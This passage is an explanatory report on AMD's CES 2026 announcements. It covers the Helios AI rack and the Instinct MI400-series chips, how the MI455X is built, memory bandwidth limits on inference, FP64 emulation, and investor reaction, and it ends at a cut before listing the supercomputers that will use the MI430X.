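# AMD at CES 2026: the Helios AI rack, the Instinct MI400 chips and the forecast of yotta-scale computing

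## What did AMD announce at CES 2026?

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs processors for personal computers, game consoles and data centers, and is the strongest competitor of Nvidia, the dominant maker of artificial intelligence (AI) chips. On 5 January 2026, AMD's chair and chief executive, Lisa Su, gave the opening keynote of CES, the annual consumer electronics trade show in Las Vegas. Her main exhibit was Helios, a rack (a large cabinet of computers) in which 72 of AMD's new AI chips work as one machine. She also introduced a smaller version of those chips, previewed their successor for 2027, launched laptop processors, and forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow a hundredfold within five years.

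In the press release for the keynote, AMD (2026) said it had "launched" chips for PCs and for machines such as cars and robots, but had given only an "early look" at Helios. The table lists the announcements in rough order of importance. Its last column gives the date by which AMD had already made each product public.

| Announcement | What it is | Status on 5 January 2026 | Already public |
|---|---|---|---|
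| Helios | Rack with 72 MI455X chips and 18 Venice processors | Previewed, launch due later in 2026 | June 2025 |
| Instinct MI455X | The AI chip inside Helios | Previewed, on stage for the first time | November 2025 |
| Instinct MI440X | AI chip for eight-chip servers in companies' own data centers | Introduced, without a date | New |
| Instinct MI500 series | The next generation of AI chips | Previewed, launch due in 2027 | Name and year in June 2025 |
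| EPYC "Venice" | The general-purpose processor inside Helios | Previewed, on stage for the first time | June 2025 |
| Instinct MI430X | AI chip for supercomputers | Shown as part of the range | November 2025 |
| Ryzen AI 400 and PRO 400 | PC processors | Launched, first PCs due in January | New |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 392 and 388 | Processors for thin laptops and small desktops | Launched | New |
| Ryzen AI Halo | Small desktop computer for AI developers | Introduced, due in the second quarter | New |
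| Ryzen AI Embedded | Processors for cars, medical devices and robots | Launched | New |
| Education pledge | $150 million for AI in classrooms and communities | Commitment | New |

None of the new data center hardware was on sale yet, and AMD had already disclosed much of it. Su had unveiled Helios in June 2025 at AMD's conference in San Jose. According to ITPro's *AMD chief exec Lisa Su says its new Helios AI rack is...*, Andrew Dieckmann, who runs AMD's data center GPU business, gave the new chip's main figures then, including its memory and peak speed. On 4 November, AMD (2025) named the MI430X in its quarterly results. A week later, at a meeting for financial analysts, AMD (2025) described the MI455X and the MI430X, set the third quarter of 2026 as the target for Helios, and scheduled a rack with MI500 chips for 2027.

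At CES in January 2026, Su had a Helios rack on stage that weighed nearly 7,000 pounds (about 3.2 tonnes) and held up an MI455X in public for the first time, according to the transcript in Rev's *AMD at CES 2026*. AMD also announced the MI440X and, for the first time, disclosed the MI500's architecture, manufacturing process and memory type. It claimed the MI500 would bring up to 1,000 times the AI performance of the MI300X of 2023. Su was slightly vaguer about the schedule than AMD had been in November, calling Helios "exactly on track to launch later this year" without naming a quarter. AMD launched it in July 2026.

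### What the figures measure

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To produce text, a computer multiplies large tables of these numbers, called matrices, by other tables that represent the words so far. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer, can do this, but it uses much of its area to handle varied instructions in sequence. An AI accelerator uses most of its area for circuits that perform thousands of identical multiplications and additions at once. Accelerators developed from graphics chips, and the industry still calls them GPUs (graphics processing units), although AMD's Instinct GPUs do not drive a screen.

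Accelerators are used for training and inference. In training, they run huge amounts of text or images through an unfinished model, measure how wrong its predictions are, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, after which the parameters stay fixed. In inference, the finished model produces an answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. The computing power needed for training depends on how ambitious the developer is, while inference needs more as more people use the model for longer. Su said that the computing power needed to train the leading models had grown more than fourfold every year for a decade, and that the number of tokens from inference had grown a hundredfold in two years.

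An accelerator's speed is usually measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, the number of additions and multiplications it can do each second on numbers with a fractional part. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, an exaflop 10^18, a zettaflop 10^21 and a yottaflop 10^24. AMD calls the coming era of computing "yotta-scale", referring to yottaflops across all the world's AI computers combined. Su said a single Helios rack delivers up to 2.9 exaflops, which the press release rounded up to 3.

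That number means little without the precision, the number of bits in which the chip stores each number it works on. A number of 16 bits can take about 65,000 different values, a number of 4 bits only 16. Shorter numbers are cruder, but a chip can process more of them in the same time. Engineers write FP16, FP8 and FP4 for floating-point numbers of 16, 8 and 4 bits. Developers do most training at 16 or 8 bits and often go down to 8 or 4 for inference, where a little rounding does less harm. In June 2025 Dieckmann gave the new chip 40 petaflops at FP4 and 20 at FP8. Multiplying by 72 chips gives:

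- at FP4, 72 × 40 = 2,880 petaflops, or about 2.9 exaflops
- at FP8, 72 × 20 = 1,440 petaflops, or about 1.4 exaflops

The headline figure of 2.9 exaflops is for FP4, and a customer who trains a model at 8 bits can expect at most half of that. The figure was also a forecast, based on projections AMD's engineers made in November 2025, according to a footnote on the company's web page for the show.

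Precision also explains why the press release can credit one rack with 3 exaflops and still call Alice Recoque, a supercomputer that will fill a hall with AMD chips, "France's first exascale supercomputer". The rack's figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, and an exaflop is much harder to reach at 64 bits (FP64), the precision at which scientists rate supercomputers. Simulations of weather or nuclear reactions need 64 bits to limit the rounding errors that accumulate over billions of steps.

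Precision also determines how much memory a model takes up. A model with a trillion parameters, the size for which AMD advertises Helios, needs 2 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. An MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone take at least five chips at 16 bits, three at 8 bits and two at 4 bits. Inference needs additional memory for the text being processed. Training needs much more, because a common method stores several extra numbers with each parameter to guide its corrections, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. For a trillion parameters, that is 16 terabytes, around half of the 31 terabytes in a Helios rack.

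The memory has to be fast as well as large. For each token it produces, an accelerator must read the parameters it uses from memory again, and for much of inference this takes longer than the arithmetic. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package and are joined to it by thousands of short connections. The 2026 generation is HBM4. In an analyst's note from the week after the show, *At CES, NVIDIA Rubin and AMD "Helios" Made Memory the Future*, Burke (2026) observed that Nvidia and AMD had both put memory capacity and bandwidth first in their new racks.

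If engineers divide each multiplication in a model among eight GPUs, for example, the GPUs have to exchange partial results at every layer, many times for each token, and all of them wait for the slowest exchange. A scale-up network handles this traffic by linking the GPUs within a rack so closely that each can read and write the others' memory. A scale-out network connects the racks to one another, over longer distances and at lower speed, for work they can do more independently. During training, for instance, each rack may process its own share of the text before pooling its corrections with the rest. For Helios, Su gave figures of 260 terabytes per second of scale-up bandwidth within the rack and 43 terabytes per second of scale-out bandwidth to everything outside it.

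### AMD and Nvidia at the end of 2025

The Decoder's *AMD unveils AI accelerators and laptop chips at CES 2026* called AMD Nvidia's strongest competitor but said it had not matched Nvidia's success. That seems an understatement given the two companies' data center revenue. AMD (2026) reported $5.4 billion for the last quarter of 2025 and $16.6 billion for the year. NVIDIA (2026), whose financial year ends a month later, reported $62.3 billion for the quarter and $193.7 billion for the year.

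Nvidia's data center business was between eleven and twelve times the size of AMD's. The gap in accelerators alone was almost certainly wider, because AMD's figure includes its EPYC server processors. AMD was a leading supplier of server processors, with about 40% of the market's revenue by its own account. AMD was not catching up with Nvidia, since its data center revenue in the quarter was 39% higher than a year before, while Nvidia's was 75% higher. Nvidia's net profit for the quarter was $43.0 billion, more than AMD's total revenue for 2025 ($34.6 billion).

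AMD already had a foothold with the most important customers. In November it said that seven of the world's top ten AI companies used its Instinct accelerators, and in January Su put the number at eight. In the autumn it had also won large orders for the coming generation from OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle. Deliveries were due to start in the second half of 2026 and depended on a kind of product that AMD had never shipped.

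That product was the whole rack, whereas AMD had mainly sold accelerators for servers of eight, which other manufacturers built and data center operators then wired together. Nvidia was already delivering racks in which 72 GPUs shared one scale-up network. The difference hardly matters for a small model, but when a model has a trillion parameters and many simultaneous users, eight tightly linked chips run short of memory and speed, and the work spills over onto the slower network between servers. Without a comparable rack, AMD could have lost the largest customers even with a chip as good as Nvidia's.

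To sell racks, AMD needed skills that a chip designer does not normally have, in cooling, power supply, cabling and the testing of complete systems, and it bought many of them. Constellation Research's *AMD previews Instinct MI500 GPUs, physical AI, Helios integrated racks* describes Helios as the product of AMD's purchase of ZT Systems, a builder of data center servers. AMD kept that company's designers and sold its factories to the contract manufacturer Sanmina in the autumn of 2025. ITPro reported that at the unveiling in June, Su had stressed that AMD was designing all the parts of a rack together for the first time, as "a unified system". Selling Helios racks also lets AMD sell its CPUs and networking chips along with its GPUs.

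The MI440X is for buyers who do not need a three-tonne, liquid-cooled rack. It fits into infrastructure not specifically designed for AI clusters, according to Reuters' *AMD shows off new higher performing AI chip at CES event* (2026), and lets companies keep their data within their own facilities, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. King led his Bloomberg report, *AMD unveils new chip for corporate data centers, talks up demand*, with the chip and presented it as part of AMD's attempt to dent Nvidia's "stranglehold" on AI hardware. Nvidia unveiled Vera Rubin, its own rack-scale platform for 2026, on 5 January, the same day as AMD's announcement.

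### How investors reacted

AMD's shares closed about 3% lower at $214.35 on Tuesday 6 January, the first trading day after the keynote, according to Ad Hoc News' *AMD Shares Retreat Following Major AI Portfolio Reveal* (2026). But chip stocks overall rose that day. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) reported a 2.8% gain in the PHLX index of chip stocks, and The Standard's *Chip stocks jump on AI optimism Dow ends at record high* (2026) reported that the index reached an all-time high.

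Investors favored makers of memory and storage. Hwang reported in *Dow, S&P 500 Reach Record Highs... Micron Soars 10%* that SanDisk rose 28% in one day and Micron 10%, enough for Micron to overtake AMD in market value. The Standard linked the rally to a CES speech in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a new layer of storage in the company's coming systems. Nvidia's own shares slipped by 0.45%.

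The financial news site Invezz (2026) attributed AMD's fall to profit-taking by people who had bought at $100 or $200, and to automatic selling after the price closed below its 50-day average of about $227. The second explanation is doubtful because the shares had already closed below that average on Monday, at roughly $221, before Su spoke. Profit-taking is more plausible after a year in which the price had risen by 77%. Invezz's *Why is AMD stock plunging sharply on Thursday* (2026) reported that the shares lost nearly 3% more that day and traded at $204.53, about 7% below their level before the keynote. The shares may also have fallen simply because shareholders had known about Helios since June and its schedule since November, and the keynote included no new large order.

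## How is the MI455X chip built?

The MI455X is a package of twelve pieces of silicon, called dies, with twelve stacks of memory around them. It has 320 billion transistors, compared with 185 billion in the MI355X it replaces, according to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*. Su held up the chip in January, but AMD explained most of the design only when it launched the chip on 23 July 2026. AMD's white paper calls the architecture CDNA 5, the fifth generation of the circuit layout and instructions that AMD uses in its data center GPUs.

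| Part | Number | Manufacturing process | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die (XCD) | 8 | 2 nanometers | Arithmetic |
| Base die (FCD) | 2 | 3 nanometers | Cache, memory control and traffic between compute dies |
| Input/output die | 2 | 3 nanometers | Links to the CPU, the other GPUs and the network |
| HBM4 stack | 12 | Memory chips | 36 gigabytes of memory each |

TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the twelve dies. "2 nanometers" is TSMC's name for a generation of manufacturing technology, and no part of the transistor is that small.

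Four compute dies sit on top of each base die. TSMC joins them by hybrid bonding, which presses the copper contacts of two dies directly together without solder, so thousands of connections fit in a tiny area. The two base dies lie side by side, each with six memory stacks, and there is an input/output die at each end of the package. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, another TSMC technique, CoWoS-L, connects these side-by-side parts. It places small silicon bridges under the edges of adjoining dies.

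### Why AMD builds from small dies

The machines that print circuits onto a silicon wafer can expose about 858 square millimeters at a time, so a single die normally cannot be larger. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the processing silicon in an MI455X at 3,470 square millimeters. That is about four times the limit, so AMD had to divide it into several dies.

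It could have used four or five very large dies, but these are wasteful. Every wafer has scattered faults, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. Suppose there is one fault per 1,000 square millimeters, placed at random (a made-up rate, though a plausible one). The chance that a die has no fault is then e^(−area/1,000):

- for a die of 800 square millimeters, e^(−0.8) = 45%
- for a die of 100 square millimeters, e^(−0.1) = 90%

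To get 800 square millimeters of good silicon, TSMC would have to make about 1,780 square millimeters of the large dies but only about 880 square millimeters of the small ones. This works only if TSMC can test the small dies before joining them, because one bad die could otherwise spoil a whole package.

Each half of a compute die has 17 compute units, according to StorageReview, and AMD switches on 16 of them. The spare unit in each half lets AMD sell the die even if one unit per half is defective.

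Separate dies also let AMD pay for the newest process only where it helps most. Arithmetic circuits still get smaller and more efficient with each new process. Cache memory and the circuits that send signals out of the package hardly shrink any more, so AMD makes them on the older 3-nanometer process.

The drawback is that moving data between dies takes more energy than moving it within one. Shan and colleagues believe that the MI455X is the first chip to reduce this energy use with active bridges, which contain circuits that refresh a signal as it crosses, rather than only wires. They infer this because a test package that TSMC showed at a conference in 2026 had the same arrangement of base dies, input/output dies and memory stacks.

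### How the compute units changed

Each compute die has 32 active work group processors, AMD's new name for its compute units. Eight dies make 256, exactly as many as in the MI355X. Both chips also have the same top clock speed of 2.4 gigahertz, or 2.4 billion cycles per second. The higher peak speed therefore comes entirely from the work that each unit does in a cycle. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026) gives this as 65,536 operations at FP4, and AMD's headline figure follows from it:

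256 units × 65,536 operations × 2.4 billion cycles per second ≈ 40.3 petaflops

AMD's exact figure is 40.26. The table gives the peak speed of both chips in petaflops, using numbers compiled by StorageReview. The 4-bit and 6-bit figures are for open formats in which each small block of numbers shares a scale factor, which offsets some of the precision lost by using so few bits.

| Precision | MI455X | MI355X | Gain |
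|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 40.26 | 10.1 | 4× |
| FP6 | 20.13 | 10.1 | 2× |
| FP8 | 20.13 | 5.0 | 4× |
| FP16 | 5.03 | 2.5 | 2× |
| FP32 | 0.315 | 0.157 | 2× |

AMD's advertised fourfold gain holds at 4 and 8 bits, but a developer who trains at 16 bits gets a twofold gain. At 64 bits the chip is very slow for its size. AMD's specification page lists 5 teraflops (0.005 petaflops), so reaching one exaflop at that precision would take nearly 2,800 Helios racks. AMD sells the MI430X for 64-bit work.

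Much of the redesign changes how a unit organizes its work. A GPU program runs as many thousands of threads, which carry out the same instructions on different data. The hardware handles threads in groups called waves. In the MI355X, a wave had 64 threads, but the circuits that processed it had only 16 lanes, so each instruction took four cycles. In the MI455X, a wave has 32 threads and the circuits have 32 lanes, and a new instruction can start every cycle.

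Smaller waves also lose less time when threads take different paths. If a program treats negative numbers differently from positive ones, a wave with both kinds has to run both sets of instructions, with some lanes idle each time. A single thread that takes a different path now delays 31 others instead of 63. Each thread can also use up to 1,024 registers instead of 256. Registers are small stores for the numbers a thread is working on, so programs that need many intermediate results can keep more of them inside the unit.

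Nvidia's GPUs already worked in groups of 32 threads. xpu.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* (2026) describes CDNA 5 as AMD's move to bring its design into line with that of Nvidia, the market leader. Shan and colleagues call the instruction set a clone of the one in Hopper, an earlier Nvidia generation. The similarity should help programmers move code from Nvidia, although xpu.pub observed that AMD preferred to advertise speed. The change makes extra work for AMD's own software teams at first because the MI455X and the MI355X have completely different instruction sets, as Shan and colleagues point out, and AMD now has to write and test low-level code for both.

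Before CDNA 5, AMD's compute accelerators had used variations of one basic design, called GCN, for nearly 15 years, according to Chips and Cheese. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes CDNA 5 as the biggest overhaul since AMD began a separate line of server GPUs. The new design borrows from RDNA, the architecture of AMD's gaming cards. But Chips and Cheese's *Scrying the AMD GFX1250 LLVM Tea Leaves* found from the chip's software tools that AMD has also removed nearly all the remaining graphics features.

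### Caches and the Tensor Data Mover

Faster compute units also need data faster. Caches help by keeping recently used data on the chip, so the units do not have to fetch it from HBM again. In the MI355X, each compute die had its own 4-megabyte cache, and all eight shared a 256-megabyte cache in the dies below. The MI455X replaces both layers with a single 96-megabyte cache in each base die, directly underneath the four compute dies that use it.

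Total cache capacity has fallen from 288 megabytes to 192, but the two new caches together deliver 54 terabytes per second, which AMD says is three times the rate of the old shared cache. When one compute die fetches data, the other three on the same base die can now use it too. Previously, each die needed its own copy in its small cache.

According to Chips and Cheese, however, a compute unit cannot read the cache in the other base die. If both halves of the chip work on the same parameters, each cache has to hold a copy, so the useful capacity is closer to 96 megabytes than to 192. Data from memory on the far side crosses a link between the base dies that carries about 14 terabytes per second, counting both directions. That looks sufficient, because if a program spreads its data evenly over all twelve stacks, half of all reads cross the link, or at most about 11.7 terabytes per second.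 Operators can also avoid most of this traffic by setting up the chip as two halves, each with its own six stacks.

The Tensor Data Mover moves data from the memory or cache into the compute unit. Each unit has 384 kilobytes of local storage, twice as much as before, but the matrices in a language model take up many megabytes. Programs therefore split the matrices into small blocks, called tiles, multiply them tile by tile and add up the results. AMD says that in the older design, tiles passed through the registers on their way to local storage, which took up register space and instructions that the arithmetic could have used.

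Each unit in the MI455X has a data mover that copies a tile straight into local storage while the unit multiplies the previous one. The program gives the mover a short description of the tile's location and its shape, in up to five dimensions. Shan and colleagues call the mover almost identical to the Tensor Memory Accelerator in Nvidia's chips.

The chip can also deliver one tile to several units at once. When the units multiply matrix A by matrix B, for example, all those working on the same rows of the result need the same tile of A. The chip now reads that tile from the cache once and copies it to each of them. AMD describes this as up to four times the bandwidth. Chips and Cheese points out that the copying happens after the cache, so the cache and the HBM have less data to deliver but don't become any faster.

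### Memory bandwidth and the speed of text generation

Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, and each connection carries about 7.6 gigabits per second. In bytes, the bandwidth of the whole chip is:

12 stacks × 2,048 bits × 7.6 gigabits per second ÷ 8 ≈ 23,300 gigabytes per second, or 23.3 terabytes per second

The MI355X reached 8 terabytes per second with eight memory stacks of 1,024 connections each, or 7.8 gigabits per second per connection. The new chip's connections are slightly slower, but there are three times as many. AMD had to enlarge the base dies to fit them in. According to Shan and colleagues, the edge that faces the memory is 32 millimeters long, enough for three stacks in a row. On the earlier MI300X it was 29 millimeters, which left room for only two.

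AMD (2025) presented its plans for Helios at its Advancing AI event on 12 June 2025, where, according to Shan and colleagues, it advertised 19.6 terabytes per second. An AMD brochure with a 2026 copyright still gives that number, marked as an engineering projection. By the launch in July 2026, the figure had risen by 19% to 23.3 terabytes per second. Since the number of connections is fixed, each must now run at 7.6 gigabits per second instead of about 6.4.

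For a chatbot, this increase may be worth more than an equal increase in petaflops. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, which occupies 70 gigabytes and fits easily on one MI455X. If the model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes to produce one token for one user. It also has to do about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. At the chip's peak rates:

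- reading the parameters takes 70 gigabytes ÷ 23.3 terabytes per second = 3.0 milliseconds
- the arithmetic takes 140 billion operations ÷ 20.13 petaflops = 0.007 milliseconds

Reading the data from memory takes about 430 times as long as calculating with it. The compute units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling the chip's petaflops would not make it faster here. The user gets at most 333 tokens per second. With the 2025 bandwidth figure of 19.6 terabytes per second, the limit would have been 280, and on the MI355X it is 114.

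Operators partly avoid this by serving many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every user's next token, so each added user increases the arithmetic but not the time spent reading parameters. Reading and arithmetic would in theory take equal time at about 430 users, but memory usually runs out first, because the chip also stores intermediate results for the text of each conversation (the KV cache) and rereads them for every token.

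For a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, the KV cache takes about 1.3 gigabytes per conversation of 8,000 tokens at 8 bits. The 362 gigabytes left over on an MI455X are enough for some 275 such conversations. With that many conversations, the chip must read its entire memory for each round of new tokens, which takes 18.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes roughly 2 milliseconds. So even a full chip spends most of its time reading memory. AMD describes the generating phase of language models as "memory-bound".

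Arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, often limits the chip's speed when it processes a user's prompt, since it can work on all the words at once, and in training, where it handles large batches of text. The MI455X also has more arithmetic capacity relative to its memory bandwidth than the MI355X. At FP8 it can do about 860 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, up from about 630.

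### How much of the peak a program can reach

All the speeds in the table above are theoretical. AMD's engineers calculated them in June 2026 from the chip's design, assuming that every unit does useful work in every cycle at the highest clock speed. To measure the speed a real program reaches, engineers time a large matrix multiplication. Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes 2 × M × N × K operations, and AMD's developers divide that number by the running time. If all three dimensions are 8,192, the multiplication takes about 1.1 trillion operations, so a chip that finishes it in 0.2 milliseconds runs at 5.5 petaflops.

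Results for the MI355X give an idea of the gap between peak and achieved speed. *Posts by Lixun Zhang*, on AMD's developer blog, describes a matrix multiplication program that went through ten versions. At FP16, the first version reached 0.52 petaflops and the last reached 1.49, nearly three times as much on the same hardware. The last version kept the matrix circuits busy 99% of the time but reached only about 60% of the chip's 2.5-petaflop peak. At FP4, the program reached 5.26 petaflops, or 52% of the FP4 peak, with the circuits busy 92% of the time.

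A chip can be busy in 99% of its cycles and still run at 60% of its peak, because its speed also depends on how many cycles it completes per second. A processor under full load often has to lower its clock to stay within its power limit. Zhang's FP16 result would fit an average clock of about 1.4 gigahertz instead of 2.4, unless the program lost a lot of time starting up and finishing. If the MI455X reached the same 52% of its peak at FP4, it would deliver about 21 petaflops.

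Matrix multiplication is also the easiest case, because it reuses each number many times. A complete model has many other steps, and the chip must wait for memory and for other GPUs. ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (November 2026) reported an AMD test of a Helios rack running DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. The test followed the rules of the industry benchmark MLPerf for offline work, in which all requests are available from the start. Each MI455X produced 21,333 tokens per second.

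DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 74 billion operations. At 21,333 tokens per second, that comes to 1.6 petaflops, or about 4% of the chip's FP4 peak. The real share was higher, because this estimate leaves out processing prompts and comparing each new token with the earlier text, but it was probably still far below half. Such low use is expected from the arithmetic for the 70-billion-parameter model, so it isn't a particular failing of AMD's, but it is a reason to judge such chips by the tokens they produce rather than by petaflops.

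Token throughput can also increase much more than petaflops. According to xpu.pub, the MI455X runs the model DeepSeek V4 Flash 4 to 34 times as fast as the MI355X, with the largest gains where each user receives tokens at a high rate. The chip has only four times the arithmetic throughput and 2.9 times the memory bandwidth, so much of the difference at the upper end presumably comes from the links between the 72 GPUs in a rack.

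Shan and colleagues admire the manufacturing of the MI455X but are less impressed by its compute units. They think AMD uses so much silicon because it has to make up for a weaker core design. By their count, the package contains more processing silicon than any other on the market, but its peak FP8 performance is only 15% higher than that of Rubin, Nvidia's competing chip.

Shan and colleagues mainly criticize the small size of the blocks that a single matrix instruction multiplies. CDNA 5 mostly stays at 16 by 16, while Nvidia has enlarged its blocks with every generation. Larger blocks need less data for the same amount of arithmetic, because each number the unit loads takes part in 16 multiplications in a 16 by 16 block and 32 in a block twice as wide. Shan and colleagues also criticize the lack of an equivalent to Rubin's ability to store parameters in 3 bits and expand them just before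 the multiplication. AMD says CDNA 5 has an instruction that expands compressed 4-bit values, but this saves no memory for a model that already uses FP4.

The evidence that AMD's core is weak is less clear when measured by transistor count instead of area. StorageReview lists 336 billion transistors for Rubin, slightly more than the MI455X's 320 billion, so AMD gets a higher peak speed from fewer transistors. But the MI455X uses a newer process for its compute dies and has a larger total area, and manufacturing cost depends more on area than on transistor count. The SemiAnalysis argument is therefore more convincing about cost than about peak speed. Small blocks would reduce the share of peak speed that programs reach, though AMD's larger registers and local storage may make up for some of that loss.

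## Why are there several MI400 chips?

In January AMD presented three chips in the MI400 series, each for a different kind of buyer. Each chip can leave out circuits that its buyers rarely use, which saves silicon and power. The MI455X, for example, is slow at 64-bit arithmetic by design. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators*, AMD had never before split an Instinct generation this way.

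| Chip | Buyer | Form | Main precisions | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI455X | AI developers and cloud companies | Helios rack with 72 GPUs | 4 to 16 bits | 432 GB |
| MI440X | Companies with their own data centers | Server with eight GPUs and one Venice CPU | 4 to 16 bits | Not disclosed |
| MI430X | Supercomputing centers and governments | Supercomputers, with Venice-X CPUs | 4 to 64 bits | 432 GB |

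Venice-X is a version of the Venice processor with more cache. AMD calls the government market "sovereign AI", meaning that a country runs AI on computers it controls. Governments often buy one machine for both AI and scientific research, so the MI430X has to handle the whole range of precisions.

### Why simulations need 64 bits

An FP64 number has 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. An FP32 number has 24, or about 7 decimal digits. Few instruments measure anything to 7 digits, but a physics simulation can need more precision than that because it computes each step from the result of the last one, often by adding a very small change to a large number.

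Suppose a weather model stores an air pressure of 100,000 pascals and adds 0.001 pascals at every step. Near 100,000, neighboring FP32 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so the computer rounds each sum back to 100,000. After a million steps the pressure should have risen by 1,000 pascals, but it is still 100,000. In FP64 the gap is about 0.000000000015, which is small enough for the computer to record each increase.

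A language model avoids most of this. To produce a token, it passes data through perhaps a hundred layers rather than millions of steps. It then picks from a list of scored candidates, and a small error in the scores seldom changes which candidate scores highest. Training does have the weather model's problem, because each correction to a parameter is tiny, but developers can get around it by keeping a 32-bit copy of the parameters and doing most of the arithmetic at 16 or 8 bits.

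FP64 multipliers also take up a lot of space on a chip. A multiplier works much like long multiplication on paper, combining every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. FP64 needs 53 × 53 = 2,809 small products, while a common form of FP8 needs 4 × 4 = 16. By this crude measure, one FP64 multiplier takes up as much space as about 175 FP8 multipliers.

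AMD's product page for the MI430X lists the same number of compute units and the same memory and bandwidth as for the MI455X. But the MI430X reaches 288 teraflops at FP64 and 9.2 petaflops at FP4, while the MI455X reaches 5 teraflops and 40.3 petaflops. AMD traded about 110 FP4 operations for each FP64 operation it gained.

For a supercomputer the difference is enormous. One exaflop at FP64 takes about 3,500 MI430X chips, or 200,000 of the MI455X.

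### Can AI circuits do the work of FP64?

Nvidia's Rubin instead relies partly on software for FP64 calculations. Its hardware delivers 33 teraflops of FP64, but Nvidia quotes 200 teraflops for matrix multiplication because software can combine many low-precision multiplications into a 64-bit result. AMD would have little need for the MI430X if this emulation worked for all scientific computing.

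The usual method is the Ozaki scheme, whose newer version relies on remainders. To multiply 12 by 17, for example, it can divide both by 7, 8 and 9 and keep only the remainders, which are 5, 4 and 3 for 12, and 3, 1 and 8 for 17. It then multiplies each remainder of 12 by the matching remainder of 17, so every multiplication involves only single digits. Dividing the three products by 7, 8 and 9 respectively leaves remainders of 1, 4 and 6. The only number below 504 (7 × 8 × 9) that leaves those remainders is 204, the right answer.

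The real scheme first scales the matrices to make their entries whole numbers, then uses divisors close to 255 so that the remainders fit into 8 bits. Matching FP64 takes 15 or 16 divisors, so it needs 15 or 16 matrix multiplications instead of one. This is still worthwhile if the chip is fast enough at 8 bits.

In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, six AMD researchers (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) profiled 47 configurations of 11 scientific applications and benchmarks, including simulations of molecules, neutrons and heat flow. Ten of the 11 do most of their FP64 work outside large matrix multiplications, so the Ozaki scheme can't help them much.

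Świrydowicz and colleagues confirmed that scientific programs are mostly limited by memory speed on the MI350X and MI355X, a common argument for cutting back FP64 hardware, but they point out that this depends on the chip. An MI355X can do about 10 FP64 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so memory speed limits a program that needs only one operation per byte. An MI455X can do 0.21, or fewer than two operations per 8-byte number read, so arithmetic speed would limit the same program. Of the 131 routines they measured, roughly 100 would be limited by arithmetic on the MI455X, and about 50 on Rubin.

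The team also timed emulated matrix multiplication on an MI355X, using 16 divisors:

| Rows and columns | FP64 hardware (teraflops) | Emulation (teraflops) | Emulation compared with hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38.3 | 6.7 | 0.17× |
| 4,096 | 65.5 | 66.2 | 1.01× |
| 16,384 | 69.1 | 123.9 | 1.79× |
| 40,960 | 64.4 | 136.3 | 2.12× |

Emulation is faster only on large matrices, where the multiplications take more work than splitting the inputs and reassembling the result. Storing the pieces also takes more memory. At the largest matrix size, memory use rose from 37.5 gigabytes to about 120.

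With ordinary matrices, the emulated results closely matched those of the FP64 hardware. They were also identical on three different GPUs, while the hardware results varied between them. But when the researchers rescaled the matrices in a way that should leave the product unchanged, the emulated result drifted from the correct one, and was badly wrong once the scaling factors spanned about 20 orders of magnitude. The FP64 hardware gave the right answer in all of these rescaling tests.

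Emulation looks far better on a chip with hardly any FP64 hardware. Nvidia's GB300 reached 1.1 teraflops in hardware and 74 with 8-bit emulation on very large matrices. The MI455X also has little FP64 and a great deal of FP8, so its owners may well find emulation useful for occasional matrix-heavy calculations.

The computer scientist Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, goes much further and argues that FP8 units can replace FP64 hardware across scientific computing. He modeled several kinds of calculation on the B300, the GPU in the GB300. When multiplying a matrix by a small batch of vectors, the B300 reaches 0.19 times the speed of the H100, an older Nvidia GPU, using its FP64 hardware and 2.39 times using emulation. AMD's researchers consider emulation unsuitable for this kind of memory-limited work.

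Matsuoka's numbers are theoretical upper limits, and AMD's researchers timed only multiplications of full matrices, so neither paper settles the disputed cases. AMD also has an interest in the result because it sells the MI430X. Its researchers' estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing appears to come from finding it suitable for one program in 11, which is weak evidence of how much time supercomputers spend on each kind of program. But the main argument, that a program without large matrix multiplications gains nothing from speeding them up, is hard to dispute.

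Emulation may still improve. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) describes a version for 4-bit circuits that is about as fast as an existing 8-bit version, and faster on matrices with 16,384 rows and columns. AMD's claim that the MI430X is 8.7 times as fast as Rubin at FP64 is correct for hardware FP64, but the ratio falls to 1.4 when Rubin uses emulation, which reaches 200 teraflops.

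### Which supercomputers will use the MI430X?

The stated FP64 performance of the MI430X rose during 2026. heise online's *Back to basics* reported more than 200 teraflops, along with a memory bandwidth of 19.6 terabytes per second. AMD later gave a figure of 288 teraflops, which is still a projection because the chip is not on sale. AMD expects the chip in 2027, and TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* reported a target of early 2027 for the first shipments.

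Four publicly funded supercomputers are due to use it:

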